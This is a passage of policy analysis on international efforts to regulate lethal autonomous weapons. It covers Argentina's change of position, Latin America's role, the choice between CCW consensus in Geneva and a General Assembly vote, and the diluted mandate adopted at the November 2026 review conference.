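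A missing signature does not always mean opposition. Cuba, Honduras and Venezuela did not join the statement but co-sponsored that year's General Assembly resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Argentina neither joined the statement nor co-sponsored the resolution.

Support for negotiating on the draft kept growing, and by September 2026, 47 countries had joined an updated version of Brazil's statement and 76 had backed negotiations on the draft in some form. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the coalition's monitoring project, also counts how often countries speak in Geneva. In March 2026 Brazil was one of five countries to speak ten times or more, with Russia, Austria, Pakistan and the United States. Mexico, Cuba, Colombia and Panama each spoke at least five times,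 while Argentina spoke fewer than five.

### Argentina's change of position

Argentina had declared its support for a ban by 2020 and took part in the Costa Rica conference in February 2023. Javier Milei, who wanted much closer relations with the United States and Israel, became president that December. A year into his term, on 2 December 2024, Argentina still voted for the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Nicaragua was the only country in the region that Human Rights Watch (2024) listed as abstaining.

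Argentina abstained on the next resolution, on 1 December 2025, along with China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The text was mild, asking the CCW's members to finish work on the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", and Stop Killer Robots had been disappointed that it went no further.

The timing suggests that the change had more to do with Washington than with the resolution's text. The United States neither opposed nor abstained on the 2024 resolution, but it voted against the 2025 one. Argentina was moving towards American positions on other matters too. In the same UN session, it opposed a call to end the American embargo on Cuba for the first time. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina backs US embargo on Cuba for first time in UN history* linked that vote to Milei's support for the United States and the financial rescue his government had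 received from it. Argentina also joined the United States in voting against a resolution on keeping human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records. On the 2025 autonomous weapons resolution, however, Argentina abstained rather than voting no with the United States.

Argentine diplomats have not directly explained the abstention, but they have given reasons for caution. In October 2025 Argentina told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it wanted to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons and to balance legitimate defence needs with the protection of human life. It hoped that countries now taking different approaches would reach consensus, and it did not ask for a treaty.

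In a separate submission on military AI that year, Argentina warned against "general or premature regulations" that might restrict the development of legitimate defensive technologies. In the same document, it described meaningful human control as an "essential operational and normative condition". A government can therefore accept Devoto's standard without supporting the treaty she wants to base on it. Argentina also recalled in the submission that it had dissociated itself from the Pact for the Future, a 2024 UN agreement. Brazil's joint statement cites that pact, which may have given Argentina another reason not to join the statement.

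On 29 October 2026 the disarmament committee voted on a stronger text calling for the CCW to move on to negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, names the five states that voted against it: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina was not among them, but nine unnamed states abstained, so it may have abstained rather than returned to supporting the resolution.

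This is a considerable loss for Devoto. In 2020 she had met an Argentine government that shared the campaign's aim and only needed persuading to act on it. By 2025 the region could no longer claim to be united, and the exception was Argentina, the country where she had the most contacts and experience.

### What a bloc without the weapons can achieve

One argument for Latin American leadership is the region's size. It has about a sixth of the UN's 193 members, so when its governments agree they provide a large share of any majority. They also have some moral authority. None of them is on Docherty and Wareham's list of the countries investing most heavily in these weapons, so it is hard to accuse them of writing rules to protect their own programmes.

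A sceptic would answer that countries without autonomous weapons give up little by renouncing them. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so dozens of signatures from such countries may leave the number of these weapons unchanged. The talks of November 2026 gave this objection some support. Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among seven states pushing for a binding treaty, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). ABC Color's *Casi un centenar de países muestran su apoyo a un tratado* (2026) reports that observers counted 98 countries in favour of a treaty. But the United States, Russia and Israel still opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

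Leadership can still be worthwhile if it changes what other governments will support. France signed a statement that Brazil read out, which is a small sign of this, although France may have changed its mind for its own reasons. Latin American diplomats have also done procedural work that a campaign cannot do itself. Elmer Schialer of Peru, for example, drafted the negotiating mandate that went to the November conference, though he did so as a committee chair rather than on Peru's behalf.

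### The Tlatelolco comparison

Latin America has banned a weapon from its territory before. Under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in Mexico in 1967, the region's states agreed not to test, make, acquire or use nuclear weapons, and not to let other countries station them on their soil. Although these states had no nuclear weapons, they obtained a legal commitment from the five recognised nuclear powers, in a separate protocol, not to use or threaten to use such weapons against the treaty's members.

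The commitment covered only the region and did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to give up any warheads or to refrain from aiming them at countries elsewhere. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could stop Latin American armies and police forces from buying them and could keep foreign forces from basing them in the region. Outside powers might also promise, in a protocol like Tlatelolco's, not to use them there, but the treaty would not protect civilians in Ukraine or Sudan.

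A regional ban would also be harder to check than a nuclear one. Nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium, which international inspectors can account for. Autonomous weapons require no comparable material, and one may differ from a permitted drone only in its software.

Tlatelolco influenced other regions, and states in the South Pacific, Africa and Asia later set up their own nuclear-free zones. In 2023 Article 36 hoped that other regions would similarly imitate the Belén Communiqué. In March 2026 the African members of the CCW jointly declared their support for a binding treaty, though it is unclear how much the Latin American example influenced them.

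The region was also divided over nuclear weapons at first. Argentina signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1967 but ratified it only in 1994, after giving up its own nuclear programme, and Cuba did not join fully until 2002.

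## Where to negotiate: consensus in Geneva or a vote in New York

Latin American governments and their allies can easily outvote the opponents of a treaty, but the CCW, which meets in Geneva, decides by consensus. All 128 member states would have to agree to negotiate a new protocol on autonomous weapons, agree on its text, and then agree to adopt it.

Under the consensus rule in Geneva, a reluctant government can hold out for a weaker mandate, take part in the talks and object again at the end, so it has little need to walk out. Other delegations tend to draft with its objection in mind. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that have most notably used the rule to block proposals for a binding treaty.

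At the CCW's 2021 Review Conference, a meeting held every five years, campaigners wanted a mandate to negotiate. States instead told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN 2022). They gave it ten days of meetings the following year. Stop Killer Robots called the result "shockingly short" of what was needed.

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so a majority could get around the Geneva talks' consensus rule by convening a negotiating conference and allowing it to vote when consensus failed. No government would have to attend. Human Rights Watch also prefers the Assembly because it includes countries outside the CCW and can consider human rights and policing. The Geneva talks concentrate on the law of war.

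### How the Arms Trade Treaty escaped a veto

The Arms Trade Treaty, for which Devoto campaigned, is the clearest example of a text that was blocked under consensus and later adopted by a vote. Argentina and Costa Rica were among the seven governments that started the process in the General Assembly in 2006. The United States voted against their proposal, and when it changed its position in 2009, it insisted that the negotiating conference work by consensus. That conference ended without a treaty in July 2012, after the United States and then Russia asked for more time.

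A second conference met in March 2013 under the same rule. On 28 March Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text by objecting to it. But the resolution convening the conference had kept the subject on the Assembly's agenda, so supporters could take the text straight there. The Assembly adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, and the treaty came into force in December 2014.

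Devoto did not draw this comparison with the Arms Trade Treaty, or say which forum she preferred, when she spoke to Télam or La Marea. The comparison has obvious appeal for her campaign, but the politics were much easier in 2013. The three objectors were isolated, and the United States, the world's largest arms exporter, voted in favour. It is now one of the objectors on autonomous weapons. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty also had a finished text to vote on, produced by a conference that the Assembly had convened. The CCW is a separate treaty with its own members, so the Assembly would have to start a new negotiation, although it could use whatever states had drafted in Geneva.

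Even the successful vote did not bring all the big arms exporters into the treaty. China joined in 2020, Russia has stayed out, and the United States signed it but never ratified it.

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a closer parallel to the present dispute. The General Assembly convened the negotiations by majority vote, against the wishes of most nuclear-armed states, and Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican diplomat, presided. The treaty was adopted with 122 states in favor, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

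### Leaving the UN altogether

A group of states can also negotiate on its own. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons, and that October Canada invited any government that wanted a ban to help write one. Negotiators finished the text in Oslo the next September, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway started a similar process in 2007, after the CCW failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions. Peru hosted one of the meetings that followed, and 107 states adopted a convention in Dublin in May 2008.

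Both processes moved quickly because the governments taking part already wanted a ban. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Both processes also depended on a government willing to host, pay for and defend the negotiation, and no state has yet offered to do this for autonomous weapons. Devoto's circle had already discussed the idea with diplomats in Buenos Aires in 2020.

### Four resolutions in New York

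On 17 October 2023, Devoto was at UN headquarters for a round table organised by the Austrian delegation. About forty people packed into a small room, and the magazine La Marea interviewed her during a break. She was not among the three speakers, who all came from organisations in the coalition. The magazine does not mention any meetings she had with delegations, so her lobbying around the Assembly is harder to trace than her work in Paraguay.

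Two months later, on 22 December, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, 78/241, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against, while China and Israel abstained. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report back. On 2 December 2024, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/62, which called for consultations in New York, by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

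Those consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Officials from 96 countries attended, including some from at least two dozen countries outside the CCW. Reaching Critical Will lists SEHLAC in the sessions on the Secretary-General's report, on security and on ethics, but does not say whether Devoto spoke for it. TEDIC, her Paraguayan ally, spoke in the session on technology. Argentina's government is not listed as a speaker in any thematic session.

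Resolution 80/57, on which Argentina abstained in December 2025, asked the CCW only to finish its elements. It put the subject on the Assembly's next agenda but arranged no further consultations in New York. In committee, 156 states had voted for it. Løvold reports that the firmer 2026 text passed the same committee by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions.

The four resolutions asked for a report, a meeting, a finished list in Geneva and then negotiations in Geneva. None of them opened negotiations in New York, so their large majorities do not show how many states would vote to move the subject out of the CCW. Some governments probably voted yes because the text kept it there.

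### What the experts agreed in September 2026

In 2023 the CCW's members gave the expert group until the end of 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in his briefing to the May 2025 consultations (Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The wording allowed opponents of a treaty to help draft its possible contents without committing to one.

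The group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. They describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, when no human operator intervenes. They keep the restriction to lethal systems and the word "identify", which Human Rights Watch had criticised. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, while the final one requires only that they operate together. Read literally, it could cover a surveillance sensor that belongs to no particular weapon but can pass on a target. Sari expects such questions to return in any negotiation.

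The practical measures are more substantial. A Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), lists limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation, a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible, safeguards against biased data and operators who trust the machine too readily, and a rule that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* reports that the text affirms the need for meaningful human control, which is Devoto's standard, but the Japanese account describes the requirement as use under responsible human command and control. A commander who never sees the individual target could satisfy the second wording.

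The group's text lacks the prohibitions Devoto's coalition wanted. The ICRC observed that the group had only restated general principles of the law of war, and that a ban on unpredictable weapons had been dropped despite broad support. The text also has no ban on weapons that target people. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that American and Russian delegates had pushed to delete or weaken widely supported provisions.

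### The proposals for November

The Review Conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 had to decide what to do with these elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. They argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements during the negotiation, without another round of discussion first. The draft mandate by Peru's Elmer Schialer had the same goal but a slower timetable.

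The United States proposed a non-binding document and argued in a paper dated 4 November that states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Both are advantages, though a government can abandon a voluntary text as easily as revise it. The claim about speed is also hard to reconcile with the American timetable, which allowed until the end of 2029 for a first version and until 2031 for the report.

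| Proposal or decision | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

ABC Color attributed its count of 98 supporters to observers of the talks. The same count appears in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, so the observers may well have been from the coalition. News agencies estimated around 100.

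### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

The conference went badly from the first morning. Russia objected to the participation of observers, especially the European Union, and the states never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they continued informally. "Some countries have the power and others the majority," the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters, as quoted in Spanish in Teletica's *Países abren la vía a un pacto de regulación mundial* (2026). On the last night delegates argued for hours over a few words and finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

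Under the mandate they adopted, which Bot Mutiny quotes in English, the expert group is "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, again without prejudging its nature. According to 日本時事新聞, the group must examine how existing law applies, which measures would help states carry it out, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. In its report to the CCW's 2028 meeting, the group must then recommend a legal form, including whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The first session starts on 1 March 2027.

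Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that some countries had opposed the word "negotiate" but eventually accepted "elaborate". He called the agreement a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate that does not really clear the way to a binding instrument. A diplomat from a country that favours new law described it as "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). None of these reports quotes Devoto or SEHLAC.

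The choice of verb matters less than one might think from the overnight argument over it. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, while the Geneva group does not know whether it is writing a protocol or guidelines. Any state that prefers guidelines can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028.

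Thöni is right that there has been progress. The group's task has grown from possible measures in 2021 to elements of an instrument in 2023 and now to a whole instrument, and the Americans did not get the five years they wanted. But the campaigners' reading is more accurate on whether the rules will bind anyone, which matters most to Devoto. Before the conference, the coalition had said that a mandate with no specified outcome would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". Its allies accepted one anyway, presumably because the alternative that night was no mandate.

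A complete failure in the CCW might have strengthened the case for leaving it. Belgium had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. Hesitant governments can now justify waiting because a new mandate runs until 2028.

### A treaty with or without the military powers

Japan's government has made a good case for staying in Geneva. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it argued that rules could be effective in a severe security environment only if they were made by consensus, with every state that has the technology taking part. Japan's neighbours include China, North Korea and Russia, and a treaty that those three ignored would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs.

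Supporters of a vote reply that a treaty can influence countries that never join it. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but its forces hardly used anti-personnel mines for about three decades after 1991. This evidence is encouraging but fragile. The United States sent such mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Autonomous weapons may be harder to stigmatise than mines, because armies expect them to become more useful.

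Waiting for consensus also has drawbacks. The CCW has not adopted a new protocol since 2003, and by August 2026 there were already reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Waiting might not bring in the United States and Russia either, which have opposed binding rules as firmly in Geneva as in New York. If they did accept a consensus text in 2028, it might contain little more than the elements they have already agreed.

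If those two would stay out of a binding treaty wherever states negotiated it, the choice of forum depends more on the medium-sized arms producers. A treaty that France, Germany and Italy joined would restrict important suppliers as well as countries with nothing to give up. All three signed the statement that Brazil read out in September 2025, but they offered to negotiate "within the CCW", according to Automated Decision Research. Campaigners who want to move the talks to New York would first have to persuade some of the governments already on their side.
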